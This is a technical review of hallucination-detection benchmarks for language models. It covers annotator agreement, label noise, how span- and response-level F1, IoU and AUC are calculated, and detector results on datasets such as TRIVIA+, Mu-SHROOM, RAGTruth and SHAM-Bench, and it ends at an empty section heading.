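TRIVIA+, which Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon published in May 2026, has 3,224 answers based on source texts. Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences make no claim relevant to the question. Annotators could look up general terms online but not specific people, dates or events. In one example from their guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The source quotes Docter but doesn't give his job title, so the correct label is "not mentioned".

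After two rounds of training, the eighteen annotators had an individual accuracy of about 77%. When two of them agreed, their shared label was right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent and there had been only two possible labels, agreed labels would have been right about 92% of the time. With four labels, the figure should have been even higher, because two people who are both wrong can choose different labels. The annotators must therefore have made some of the same mistakes, which extra votes can't remove.

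For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if there was still no majority of three, another two voted. The team then removed several weak annotators, using a statistical model that estimates each person's error rate from the votes. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each item in the other two thirds. The kappa of 0.46 covers cases with three votes, so it apparently measures agreement after the team removed the weakest annotators.

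With majority voting, three independent annotators who are each right 77% of the time produce a correct label 87% of the time. The annotators who stayed were presumably more than 77% accurate, but the final labels probably still contain a fair number of mistakes.

Combining sentence labels into an answer label can add more errors. An answer takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so one unsupported casualty figure makes a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg unfaithful. If annotators wrongly rejected 5% of supported sentences, and these errors were independent, they would reject about 14% of fully supported three-sentence answers.

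### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also made four sets of deliberately worse labels for TRIVIA+. For the first set, a language model judged every answer. For the second, they picked annotators at random and used their labels wherever these differed from the final ones. For the third, they replaced final labels with randomly chosen dissenting votes, and for the fourth, they flipped labels at random. They report that 15% of the labels in each set were wrong, but the language model's labels were 74.9% accurate, so about 25% of those were wrong.

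They then scored the same detectors against each set, and the table gives the F1 scores in percent. The "judge" is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written prompt, and two other detectors use versions of that prompt.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge | Judge with examples | Judge, optimised prompt | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
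| Language model's labels | 76.3 | – | 92.9 | 91.2 | 70.8 |
| Dissenting annotators | 67.8 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| Dissenting votes | 64.4 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 61.2 |
| Random flips | 61.1 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

When a language model supplies the labels, a detector that is correct about three quarters of the time appears to be correct more than 90% of the time. The judge has no score in that row because its verdicts seem to be the labels. Adding three worked examples to the judge's prompt changes few of its verdicts, so the version with examples agrees with the original on 93% of the answers, including most of the original's mistakes. On a benchmark labelled by a language model, this detector would rank far above the fine-tuned Mistral model, although their scores differ by only three points on the human labels.

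The F1 gains for SelfCheckGPT and Mistral are less clear evidence of inflation, because their accuracy fell slightly. F1 tends to rise when the positive class is larger, and the judge labels about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, compared with 35% in the human labels.

Random flips lowered every score. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that the flips often hit easy cases that detectors had judged correctly, while human annotators dissent mostly on hard cases, where detectors make mistakes in both directions. The scores against dissenting annotators fit this explanation, but scores against dissenting votes were also 3 to 6 points lower than scores against the final labels.

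Wrong labels did less damage in training. The fine-tuned model's F1 against the final human labels fell from 66.3 to between 63.1 and 64.3, and random flips lowered it about as much as the more realistic errors did. Scores barely changed for the detectors that were given only a few labelled examples in their prompts.

### Which characters to mark

Agreement is lower when annotators have to mark the exact words. SHEEP was the basis for SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition to find hallucinated spans in answers about pictures. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, by one of the participating teams (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026), reports that 80 to 86% of the characters marked by any of the three annotators, depending on the language, were marked by only one.

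A French record in SHEEP shows how annotators can agree completely about what is wrong with an answer but mark different parts of it. A model answers that a black sheep is grazing, adding that its lowered head shows it is busy feeding on the surrounding lawn. All three annotators decided that the model had invented this. The instructions asked them to mark the fewest characters that would need editing. One marked four phrases (90 characters), another marked two longer stretches (111), and the third marked the whole answer (168). All three marked the same 74 characters, less than half of the answer.

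Mickus and colleagues measured overlap between pairs of annotators as the PsiloQA team did, dividing the number of characters both annotators marked by the number that either marked. For the sheep example, overlap averages 0.59 over the three pairs. Across all the model-written answers, it was 0.35 in English, 0.39 in French and 0.43 in both Italian and Chinese. It fell to between 0.25 and 0.32 when characters counted as shared only if both annotators also chose the same type of error.

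The finding by Ehsan and colleagues sounds worse than these averages, partly because they counted characters rather than errors. Marking a whole paragraph adds hundreds of characters to the count, while marking a wrong number adds one or two. They also found that the 10% of responses with the most marked text contained over half of all marked characters.

Disagreements between annotators had two common causes. First, some annotators marked only the wrong detail, while others also marked the correct description around it. Second, annotators differed over statements that were true but hard to confirm from the picture, such as where a photo was taken. Under the guidelines, "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere, but "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is visible, and many pictures fall between these two cases.

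### Rewriting the answer instead

Annotators might agree more if they corrected the text instead of marking the hallucinations in it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, using the 150 Chinese test answers in Mu-SHROOM. Forty participants each corrected 15 answers in a word processor that recorded their changes, so each answer had four corrected versions. Half the participants could check facts with Google and half with GPT-4o. The researchers treated every deleted token as a hallucination and compared the deletions with Mu-SHROOM's original marks.

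| Annotators who had to agree | Tokens per answer, marking | Tokens per answer, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Average agreement on a token was 0.756 when annotators rewrote the text and 0.462 when they marked errors in it. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps people more attentive, so they find more errors and agree more often. Someone who has to write a correct sentence can't easily fix only part of an error. In the original marks, annotators had highlighted only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer", even though the word was correct.

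The comparison is imperfect because the original annotators could use only Wikipedia, and because up to six of them marked each answer, which makes unanimity harder to reach than with four. Deleting more text also doesn't necessarily mean finding more errors. One participant corrected the title and year of a director's first film, then deleted the next sentence, which was about a prize won by the film that the model had wrongly named. The deletion was sensible, but an annotator following Mu-SHROOM's rule of marking as little as possible might have left that sentence unmarked.

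The agreement figures are also not corrected for chance. Two people who mark tokens at random at the same rate agree on at least half of them, so 0.462 is surprisingly low. Some annotators may have marked nearly everything and others very little, or the calculation may have left out tokens that nobody marked. To settle whether rewriting is better, researchers would need to test both methods with similar annotators and the same tools.

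The number of tokens participants deleted differed significantly by their background but not by the tool they used. Those from computing fields deleted about 3,250 tokens each, and the others, mostly humanities students, deleted about 4,070. Liu and colleagues suggest that the second group knew more about the history and art in the questions.

### When a model blames the labels

Huang and Lane ran GPT-5-mini as a detector on all of SHAM-Bench to look for problems in the benchmark's labels. The passages it flagged overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human-marked spans, or 74.9%. This measure is generous because any overlap counted, even when the detector had flagged a much longer passage.

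They then had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 missed spans into five categories. It classified 64% as labelling errors. Most of the others were overstatements (14%), unsupported details (11%) or information attributed to the wrong source (7%). If GPT-5.4 was right, about 1,600 spans, or 16% of the benchmark's total, have questionable labels.

However, only GPT-5.4 judged the human labels, and no expert checked its verdicts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini both come from OpenAI and may fail in the same ways. If GPT-5-mini misses a subtle error because the text seems supported, GPT-5.4 may well miss it too and mark the annotator's label as wrong. The TRIVIA+ experiment shows that judging one model's output by the verdicts of a similar model can be misleading.

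The category also mixes spans that the source supports with duplicates, fragments and what Huang and Lane call a "modest inference". RAGTruth's annotators marked unsupported inferences on purpose, so some of these "errors" may be correct labels under a stricter rule. In records with text that GPT-5 retrieved later, a span may look supported only because the annotator used a different source.

The 16% also doesn't estimate the overall error rate, because GPT-5.4 examined only missed spans. It could not find wrong labels among spans the detector had at least partly flagged, or hallucinations that nobody had marked. A better check would have people review a random sample of marked and unmarked text without knowing what any detector had flagged.

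### Is disagreement noise or information?

Some disagreement is plainly noise and not worth preserving. For example, one participant in the rewriting experiment missed a wrong film title that the other three had removed. The TRIVIA+ team treated disagreement mainly as noise, adding votes and removing weak annotators to reduce it.

In other cases, both annotators have a reasonable point. Bao and colleagues had FaithBench annotators discuss their differences but encouraged them to keep their own label if they were confident in it. The researchers see the low agreement on borderline cases as a reason to give those cases their own classes. A single correct label for the train that was "almost 3 hours" late would hide readers' disagreement.

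Labellers may also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, seven language models labelled 900 answers under different instructions. Under one prompt they judged whether the reference answer supported everything in the response, and under another they judged whether the response contained a factual error. For most combinations of labelling model and answering model, the second prompt brought the labels closer to those of a person who had also judged factual errors. Part of the apparent unreliability therefore came from mismatched instructions, which more votes would not have fixed.

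Ehsan and colleagues had five models mark hallucinations in SHEEP answers and compared the results with the human marks. On average, 0.11 of the three annotators marked a character that no model flagged, and 2.07 marked a character that all five models flagged. The correlation was moderate (0.39), so human disagreement is partly predictable from the text and picture and isn't only noise. But their figures imply that about 45% of all human marks were on characters that no model flagged. It is unclear from the counts alone whether those marks were careless or identified errors that the models missed.

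Mu-SHROOM's soft labels keep some of this information, but with three annotators, the share who marked a character is only a rough estimate. If a third of all readers would mark a word, there is a 30% chance that none of the three does. A share of 1/3 can also mean that one person was careless or noticed something the others had missed. SHEEP keeps each annotator's spans and comments separately under an anonymous code, so researchers can check whether the marks made by only one annotator come mostly from a few people who mark whole sentences.

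## How detector scores are calculated

Two papers report very different scores for similar detectors on RAGTruth's question-answering test set. Huang and Lane report 0.865 for a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, who built TRIVIA+, report 0.671 for a Mistral model trained the same way. Both papers call the score F1 but calculate it differently, which accounts for most of the gap.

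### One sentence, several scores

Suppose a response is one ten-token sentence. Annotators mark tokens 4 to 7, and the detector flags tokens 6 to 9.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If $G$ is the set of tokens that the annotators marked and $D$ the set that the detector flagged, then

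$$P = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D|}, \qquad R = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|D \cap G|}{|D| + |G|}$$

The two sets have four tokens each and share two, so precision, recall and token F1 are all 0.5. Niu and colleagues use the same formulas for RAGTruth but count characters, which gives long words more weight than short ones.

The Mu-SHROOM competition also counted characters, but its main score was intersection over union (IoU), the measure that the PsiloQA team used for agreement between annotators:

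$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

The two sets share two of the six tokens that appear in either one, so the IoU is 2/6, or about 0.33, if all ten tokens are the same length.

Mu-SHROOM's second score is a rank correlation (Spearman's). It compares the order of the characters by the share of annotators who marked them with their order by the probability that the detector gave them. The same order gives 1, and no relation gives 0. If every annotator marked exactly tokens 4 to 7, and the detector gives only probabilities of 1 and 0, the correlation in this example is

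$$\frac{2 \cdot 4 - 2 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{4 \cdot 6 \cdot 4 \cdot 6}} \approx 0.17$$

The detector agrees with the annotators on two hallucinated tokens and four clean ones, misses two hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags two clean ones. The correlation depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a detector that gave every hallucinated character a probability of 0.05 and every other character 0.02 would get a perfect correlation, even though it would flag nothing at a cut-off of 0.5.

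The same prediction gets a perfect sentence-level score because the sentence contains at least one marked token and the detector flagged at least one token in it. Response-level F1 applies the same rule to each whole response and calculates precision and recall over all the responses in the test set. A detector that flagged only tokens 9 and 10, neither of which is marked, would also get full credit at both levels.

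In a patent translation that Huang and Lane print as an example, GPT-5-mini flagged a lot of text, including half of the marked tokens. Its precision was 0.04 and its token F1 was 0.08, but its sentence-level F1 was 1.

### How IoU relates to F1

For a single response, IoU depends only on F1, provided that both count the same units. Write $s$ for $|D| + |G|$. The overlap is then $F_1 s/2$, and the union is $s$ minus the overlap, so

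$$\text{IoU} = \frac{F_1 s/2}{s - F_1 s/2} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

An F1 of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33, and an F1 of 0.8 to an IoU of 0.67.

Huang and Lane expect the two measures to rank detectors similarly for this reason. The rankings always agree on a single response, but averages over several responses can disagree. If one detector has an F1 of 0.5 on each of two responses and another has 0.9 and 0, the first has the higher average F1 (0.5 against 0.45) but the lower average IoU (0.33 against 0.41). IoU is lower than F1 for partial matches, so averaging IoU favours a detector that gets some responses almost exactly right and misses others entirely.

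### The effect of the hallucination rate

A detector that flags every word has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of words that are hallucinated. The same formula applies to FactCHD's answers. The table shows this baseline for the parts of SHAM-Bench, calculated from Huang and Lane's word counts.

| Data | Words per response | Hallucinated words per response | Hallucination rate, averaged over responses | F1 for flagging every word |
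|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 124.2 | 3.6 | 3.0% | 0.06 |
| RAGTruth, business overviews | 182.0 | 7.2 | 4.0% | 0.08 |
| RAGTruth, answers | 131.5 | 7.1 | 4.1% | 0.10 |
| Zhou, translations | 27.5 | 4.0 | 13.6% | 0.25 |
| FAVABench | 278.4 | 42.5 | 14.2% | 0.26 |
| FaithBench | 101.2 | 14.8 | 15.4% | 0.26 |
| HalluEntity | 182.2 | 41.4 | 22.7% | 0.37 |
| Mu-SHROOM, English | 45.6 | 15.7 | 32.6% | 0.51 |
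| Zhou, summaries | 20.5 | 9.5 | 46.6% | 0.63 |

An F1 of 0.5 would therefore be a good result on the RAGTruth summaries and worse than useless on the Zhou summaries.

The share of words that are hallucinated also affects the F1 scores of detectors that work reasonably well. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated words and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 3% of the words are hallucinated, false alarms outnumber hits by four to one and the F1 is 0.32. If 46% are hallucinated, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.83.

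F1 is still more informative than accuracy when hallucinations are rare. On ReFact, where about 4% of the tokens are hallucinated, all of Preiß's classifiers had an accuracy of 95 to 96%, but their F1 scores varied much more. The best F1 score was 0.35, which is low but well above the 0.08 a detector would get by flagging every token.

### Pooling or averaging

The rates in the table are averages over responses, which can differ a lot from the share of all words that are hallucinated. Across the three sets of summaries in SHAM-Bench, the average rate is 29.4%, but only 14.5% of the words are hallucinated. The average is higher because the Zhou summaries are short and full of errors, and each counts as much as a long RAGTruth summary.

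F1 can also be pooled or averaged. Pooled F1 is calculated once, from the total hits, misses and false alarms in the test set, while averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each response.

Imagine a test set of two responses. The first has 100 hallucinated words, and the detector flags 90 of them and nothing else. The second has two hallucinated words, and the detector flags two different words instead. The pooled F1 is

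$$\frac{2 \cdot 90}{92 + 102} \approx 0.93$$

The F1 scores for the separate responses are 0.95 and 0, so the average is 0.47. Pooling is appropriate if the aim is to find as much hallucinated text as possible. An average is a better guide to what the reader of a typical response can expect, but one wrong word in a short response can change it a lot.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) weights every span equally, regardless of length. Recall is the average share of each annotator-marked span that the detector flags, and precision is the average share of each flagged span that annotators marked. If annotators mark a 30-word sentence and a one-word date, and the detector flags only the sentence, recall is 1/2 under this rule but 30/31 when counting words. Equal weighting seems closer to how people count mistakes, though it gives responses with many separate errors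 more influence on the total.

Even papers that pool within each task can differ in how they combine the tasks. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, averaged the three RAGTruth tasks and reported an F1 of 55.9 for their 7-billion-parameter detector. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, give the same detector's overall F1 as 56.9. A one-point lead over a score copied from another paper may therefore not show that a detector is better.

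### Responses without errors

When a response has no hallucinations and the detector flags nothing, F1 becomes zero divided by zero. A score averaged over responses needs a rule for this case, but a pooled score doesn't, because the response adds nothing to any of the counts.

When a response contains no hallucinations and the detector flags nothing, one natural rule is to give a score of 1, since the detector was correct. Su and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both used this rule as a reward for training detectors, although they reported pooled scores for the finished ones. Su and colleagues found that it pushed the detector towards flagging nothing. Flagging nothing gets the full reward on every clean response, while on a hallucinated one the detector has to find the right words, and a small error lowers the reward a lot. As training went on, precision stayed fairly high and recall fell.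 Halving the influence of clean examples raised recall from 47.3 to 51.2 and F1 from 54.2 to 55.9.

Huang and Lane average F1 over responses but don't state, even in the appendix on their choice of metric, how they score a clean response when the detector flags nothing. On clean examples, they report that a small Qwen model had an average F1 of 0.13 without reasoning and 0.67 with it. Any flag on a clean response gives an F1 of 0 because there are no hallucinations to find, so the averages can be above 0 only if unflagged clean responses get a positive score. That score is presumably 1, which would mean the model left 13% of the clean responses unflagged without reasoning and 67% with it.

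Under this rule, a detector that never flags anything gets a score equal to the share of clean responses. For RAGTruth, that share can be worked out from the results in *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025), which presents a small model trained on RAGTruth to label each token. The recalls of the model's two versions are consistent with hallucinations in 160 of 900 answers, 579 of 900 business overviews and 204 of 900 summaries. The total, 943 of 2,700, also fits their overall recall and would leave about 65% of responses clean.

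SHAM-Bench has only 875 of the 900 answers. The missing 25 probably contained no hallucinations, because several results reported by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues are consistent with a test set of 875 answers that includes the same 160 hallucinated ones.

| RAGTruth test data | Responses in SHAM-Bench | Clean responses | Never flag: average F1 | Always flag: response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
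| Answers | 875 | 715 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Business overviews | 900 | 321 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 900 | 696 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

In SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini with reasoning scored 0.603 on the answers and 0.541 on the summaries, well below what a detector would score by flagging nothing. It did find many of the errors, but false alarms on clean responses greatly lower the averaged score when most responses are clean.

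An Olmo model with 7 billion parameters seems to have benefited from the rule. Huang and Lane used a program to rewrite its prompt for a higher F1, and its score rose from 0.538 to 0.790 on the answers but fell from 0.495 to 0.360 on the business overviews. With the new prompt, all three of its RAGTruth scores are within 0.03 of the baseline for never flagging, so it had probably almost stopped flagging anything there. Huang and Lane attribute the mixed effects of prompt optimisation to overfitting on the five examples per task, which may explain this prompt.

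Where errors are common, a detector can score well by flagging everything. About 91% of the Zhou summaries contain a hallucination, and each summary is one sentence long, so a detector that flagged every summary would have an average sentence-level F1 of 0.91. The highest score in SHAM-Bench on these summaries is 0.906, from a detector trained on PsiloQA that flags nearly all of them.

GPT-4-turbo's response-level scores on the business overviews are also exactly what a detector would get by flagging every overview. Niu and colleagues report a precision of 64.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 78.3. The F1 is much higher than GPT-4-turbo's 45.6 on answers, but it is no evidence that the model could tell overviews with hallucinations from those without.

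### Why 0.865 and 0.671 are not far apart

The table compares three kinds of F1 on RAGTruth's answers for two detectors trained on the dataset and for the two trivial strategies. The scores in the first two columns come from Niu and colleagues and from Kovács and Recski, and those in the last column come from Huang and Lane.

| Detector | Response-level | Pooled over characters | Averaged over responses |
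|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.682 | 0.582 | 0.865 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.702 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Always flag | 0.31 | about 0.10 | below 0.08 |

LettuceDetect's average score of 0.833 can be reconciled almost exactly with its pooled score of 0.644. Based on Kovács and Recski's precision and recall, it flagged 120 of the 160 hallucinated answers and 62 clean ones. If it had the same 62 false alarms in SHAM-Bench, it would leave 653 clean answers unflagged, which alone contribute $653/875 \approx 0.75$ to the average. To reach 0.833, it would need an average F1 of about 0.63 on the 120 hallucinated answers it flagged, which is close to the pooled score.

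The same calculation works for the business overviews. It narrowly fails for the summaries, where the clean responses alone should have given LettuceDetect a score slightly above the 0.695 that Huang and Lane report, so the two teams' runs must have differed a little.

The Mistral detector with a response-level F1 of 0.671 found 112 of the 160 hallucinated answers and also raised 62 false alarms. If its spans were about as accurate as LettuceDetect's, its averaged F1 would be

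$$\frac{653 + 112 \times 0.63}{875} \approx 0.83$$

Most of the gap between 0.671 and 0.865 therefore disappears without any change to the detector. The rest may be a real difference between detectors. The Llama 2 detector that Niu and colleagues describe raised 76 false alarms, so it would have to mark spans almost perfectly to reach 0.865. Huang and Lane probably ran a version that flagged fewer clean answers.

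Results are more useful when reported separately for responses with errors and those without, as Min and colleagues did for TokenHD. A detector that never flagged anything would score 0 on their solutions with errors and 100 on the correct ones, which would make its failure obvious.

### Thresholds and AUC

Many detectors give each token or response a probability and flag it based on a chosen cut-off. Kovács and Recski use 0.5, as do Min and colleagues. This obvious choice usually doesn't maximise F1.

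To see why, let $T$ be the expected number of hits among $n$ flagged items, and $H$ the total number of hallucinated items, so that $F_1 = 2T/(n+H)$. Flagging one more item that has a probability $q$ of being hallucinated changes this to

$$\frac{2T + 2q}{n + H + 1}$$

which is an improvement whenever $2q > F_1$. The best cut-off is therefore half of the best F1 that the detector can reach, as long as its probabilities are accurate. A detector whose best F1 is 0.6 should flag everything above 0.3.

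Choosing the cut-off with the highest F1 leads a weak detector to flag almost everything. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose SelfCheckGPT's cut-off this way. On RAGTruth's answers, one version caught 94% of the hallucinated answers but flagged about 80% of all answers. Its F1 was 0.342, hardly better than the 0.31 for flagging every answer.

They chose the cut-off for the Mistral detector in the same way, and they don't say whether they used the test data or separate validation data. If they used the test data, the cut-off partly fits chance patterns in that data, so the score will be somewhat too high. The effect is probably small with a single cut-off and 875 answers, but it would still make the comparison with their LLM judge unfair, because the judge only answers yes or no and has no cut-off to adjust.

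AUC avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Both trivial strategies get 0.5, whatever the hallucination rate. That makes AUC better than F1 for comparing results across datasets, but it is a poor guide to how many false alarms a user will see. The detector above that caught 80% of hallucinated words and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones would have a high AUC even on a dataset where four out of five of its flags were wrong.

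Huang and Lane decided against AUC because several of their detectors return only a list of spans. One could also ask a language model for probabilities, but the AUC would then depend on how well the model can quantify its uncertainty.

### Labels based on word overlap

All of these scores depend on correct labels. Some question-answering studies label answers automatically by measuring how many words each shares with a reference answer, usually with ROUGE. An answer with too little overlap counts as a hallucination. ROUGE-L, the version FactCHD uses to score explanations, can be calculated as twice the length of the longest shared word sequence, divided by the total number of words in both texts.

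Afonso II's mother shows what can go wrong. The reference answer is "Dulce of Barcelona", and two models answer as follows:

| Answer | Shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Urraca of Castile | of | $2/6 \approx 0.33$ |
| His mother was Dulce, who was a daughter of Ramon Berenguer IV, the Count of Barcelona | Dulce, of, Barcelona | $6/19 \approx 0.32$ |

The wrong answer gets the higher score because it is short. Any cut-off that accepts the correct answer also accepts the wrong one.

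*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that detectors' performance dropped steeply when a language model, instead of ROUGE, judged whether answers were factually correct. The judge's verdicts had been checked against human ones, though such judges have their own biases. The paper also found that answer length alone could work as well as some complex detectors. This may be partly because long answers tend to get low ROUGE scores and so be labeled as hallucinations, which a detector that reacts to length will then seem to find.

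Using ROUGE to choose which answers people label is less risky. For TRIVIA+, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues looked for questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, expecting more hallucinations there, and then had annotators judge the answers. This may leave out subtle errors in answers that otherwise resemble the reference. They found that detectors' AUC varied by no more than 0.05 across different levels of overlap.

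## What the results show about detectors

Most papers test their detectors on only one or two datasets. Huang and Lane ran seven detectors on SHAM-Bench, whose 6,461 records cover six tasks, including translation, summarisation and biographies. The best detector overall was a language model trained on RAGTruth. It scored 0.865 on RAGTruth's question-answering data but only 0.435 on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, which also consists of answers to questions.

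### The seven detectors

MiniCheck and AlignScore judge whole sentences. MiniCheck predicts whether a source text supports a sentence. Its developers trained it on synthetic examples. For some of these, they took summaries of real documents and deleted sentences from the documents, which left parts of the summaries unsupported. AlignScore divides the source into chunks and scores how well each sentence of the response agrees with each chunk. Its training data come from 15 existing datasets, with extra negative examples made by hiding words and filling the gaps, much as in HaDes.

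LettuceDetect and the PsiloQA detector label every token. Both are versions of ModernBERT, a small model that takes the source, question and response together as input. LettuceDetect was trained on the human labels in RAGTruth, and the PsiloQA detector was trained on GPT-4o's labels in the English part of PsiloQA.

FAVA and the RAGTruth detector are both Llama 2 models. The RAGTruth detector lists the hallucinated spans, while FAVA repeats the response with markers around them. FAVA was trained on Wikipedia-based passages with inserted errors. The seventh detector, GPT-5-mini, was given instructions and a few worked examples but no special training.

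### Home ground and elsewhere

The table gives the token-level F1 of the five detectors that mark spans or tokens. SHAM-Bench has nine parts, three of them from RAGTruth, and the fifth column is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the six parts that are not from RAGTruth.

| Detector | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth overviews | RAGTruth summaries | Other six parts | Official overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
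| RAGTruth detector | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.835 | 0.37 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5-mini, with reasoning | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.541 | 0.46 | 0.498 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.833 | 0.614 | 0.695 | 0.36 | 0.482 |
| FAVA | 0.695 | 0.243 | 0.761 | 0.32 | 0.381 |
| PsiloQA detector | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.053 | 0.35 | 0.239 |
| Never flag anything | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.77 | – | – |

The official score is the average over six tasks, two of which use only RAGTruth data. This favours the two detectors trained on RAGTruth, as Huang and Lane acknowledge. Outside RAGTruth, GPT-5-mini leads by a wide margin. The PsiloQA detector, which is last overall, does about as well there as LettuceDetect. GPT-5-mini's scores vary least across the six tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.19 for the RAGTruth detector.

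Huang and Lane describe FAVA as competitive on RAGTruth's answers and summaries, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored higher. They were surprised that FAVA got only 0.235 on FAVABench, which its own developers built. FAVA was trained on inserted errors, while the errors in FAVABench are natural, which may partly explain the low score. But FAVABench is hard for every detector. The RAGTruth detector scored highest, at 0.327, and GPT-5-mini got 0.260.

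On Mu-SHROOM, by contrast, GPT-5-mini's 0.642 may be close to the highest score possible with these labels. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) compared each annotator's marks on 154 English answers from this dataset with the majority of the other annotators, and found an average character-level F1 of 0.653. To score much higher, a detector would have to predict the majority's marks better than a typical annotator does.

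At the sentence level, GPT-5-mini has the best overall score (0.691), ahead of the RAGTruth detector and LettuceDetect (both 0.638), MiniCheck (0.632) and AlignScore (0.595). AlignScore scored only 0.290 on the business overviews. Huang and Lane suggest that it flags too many sentences there because its training data included no structured records.

### How training data shape a detector

Huang and Lane found that two of the trained detectors tend to mark about as much text as was marked in their training data, even when the test data are different. Most responses in RAGTruth contain little or no hallucinated text, and the RAGTruth detector marks too little on datasets with more errors. About 91% of the Zhou summaries contain a hallucination, and the detector's sentence-level score of 0.566 suggests that it missed between 38% and 48% of those summaries.

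The PsiloQA detector has the opposite problem. According to Huang and Lane, 96% of its training examples contain a hallucination, so it had few clean answers to learn from. In RAGTruth's question-answering data, 715 of 875 answers are clean, and the detector's average score over all 875 was 0.072. If an unflagged clean answer scores 1, the detector left at most 63 clean answers unflagged, so it wrongly flagged at least 91% of the clean answers. LettuceDetect, a similar model trained on different data, wrongly flagged about 9% of them.

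The amount of marked text in training doesn't explain all of the results. LettuceDetect was trained on the same dataset as the RAGTruth detector, but its sentence-level score on the Zhou summaries was 0.845, so it must have flagged most of them. Nor does it explain the RAGTruth detector's low score on Mu-SHROOM, where the detector marked too much text. It found 76% of the annotated text, but its precision was only 0.37. That is to be expected from a detector trained on RAGTruth's wide spans, since Mu-SHROOM's are narrow.

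In a more controlled comparison, Rykov and colleagues trained ModernBERT on PsiloQA with the same settings that LettuceDetect's developers had used for RAGTruth. On English PsiloQA answers, the spans their model marked had a 68.2% overlap (IoU) with those GPT-4o marked, compared with 43.3% for LettuceDetect. The advantage therefore comes from the training data, although some of it may reflect how GPT-4o labels text rather than better error detection.

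Combining training datasets helped little. Rykov and colleagues trained versions of mmBERT, a multilingual relative of ModernBERT, on RAGTruth's answers, on English PsiloQA, and on both. The table shows each version's percentage overlap with the human labels in three other datasets.

| Test data | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVABench | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
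| HalluEntity | 28.1 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| Mu-SHROOM, English | 40.3 | 58.5 | 55.9 |

On HalluEntity, the combined version had the lowest overlap but the best average precision, 63.4 compared with 56.3 for PsiloQA alone. Since its scores ranked the text best, a different cut-off for marking hallucinations might have improved its overlap.

### What reasoning changed

Huang and Lane also tested three prompted models with and without reasoning, where a model works through the problem before answering. Reasoning raised overall F1 from 0.425 to 0.498 for GPT-5-mini, from 0.298 to 0.442 for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.383 to 0.425 for Olmo 3 7B. The Olmo result is less clear evidence because its two scores come from separately trained versions of the model.

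The paper describes these gains as holding for every model and task, but its results include exceptions. With reasoning, Qwen's score fell on biographies (from 0.362 to 0.328) and slightly on translations, and Olmo's fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on answers based on a given passage.

Reasoning improved Qwen's results mostly by making it less likely to flag text in clean responses, those without hallucinations. Its F1 rose from 0.176 to 0.720 on RAGTruth's summaries, most of which are clean. F1 fell by 0.01 to 0.03 on four parts of SHAM-Bench where hallucination rates are among the highest (both Zhou datasets, HalluEntity and Mu-SHROOM). Reasoning apparently did not make Qwen better at marking the right words when errors were common.

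GPT-5-mini improved more broadly, scoring higher on eight of the nine parts. On translations, its precision rose from 0.26 to 0.38 while its recall stayed at 0.66. The boundaries of its error spans still often differed from the annotators'. When its span overlapped a human one but was longer, it was 23 words longer on average, although the prompt specified the shortest possible spans.

### Inserted and natural errors

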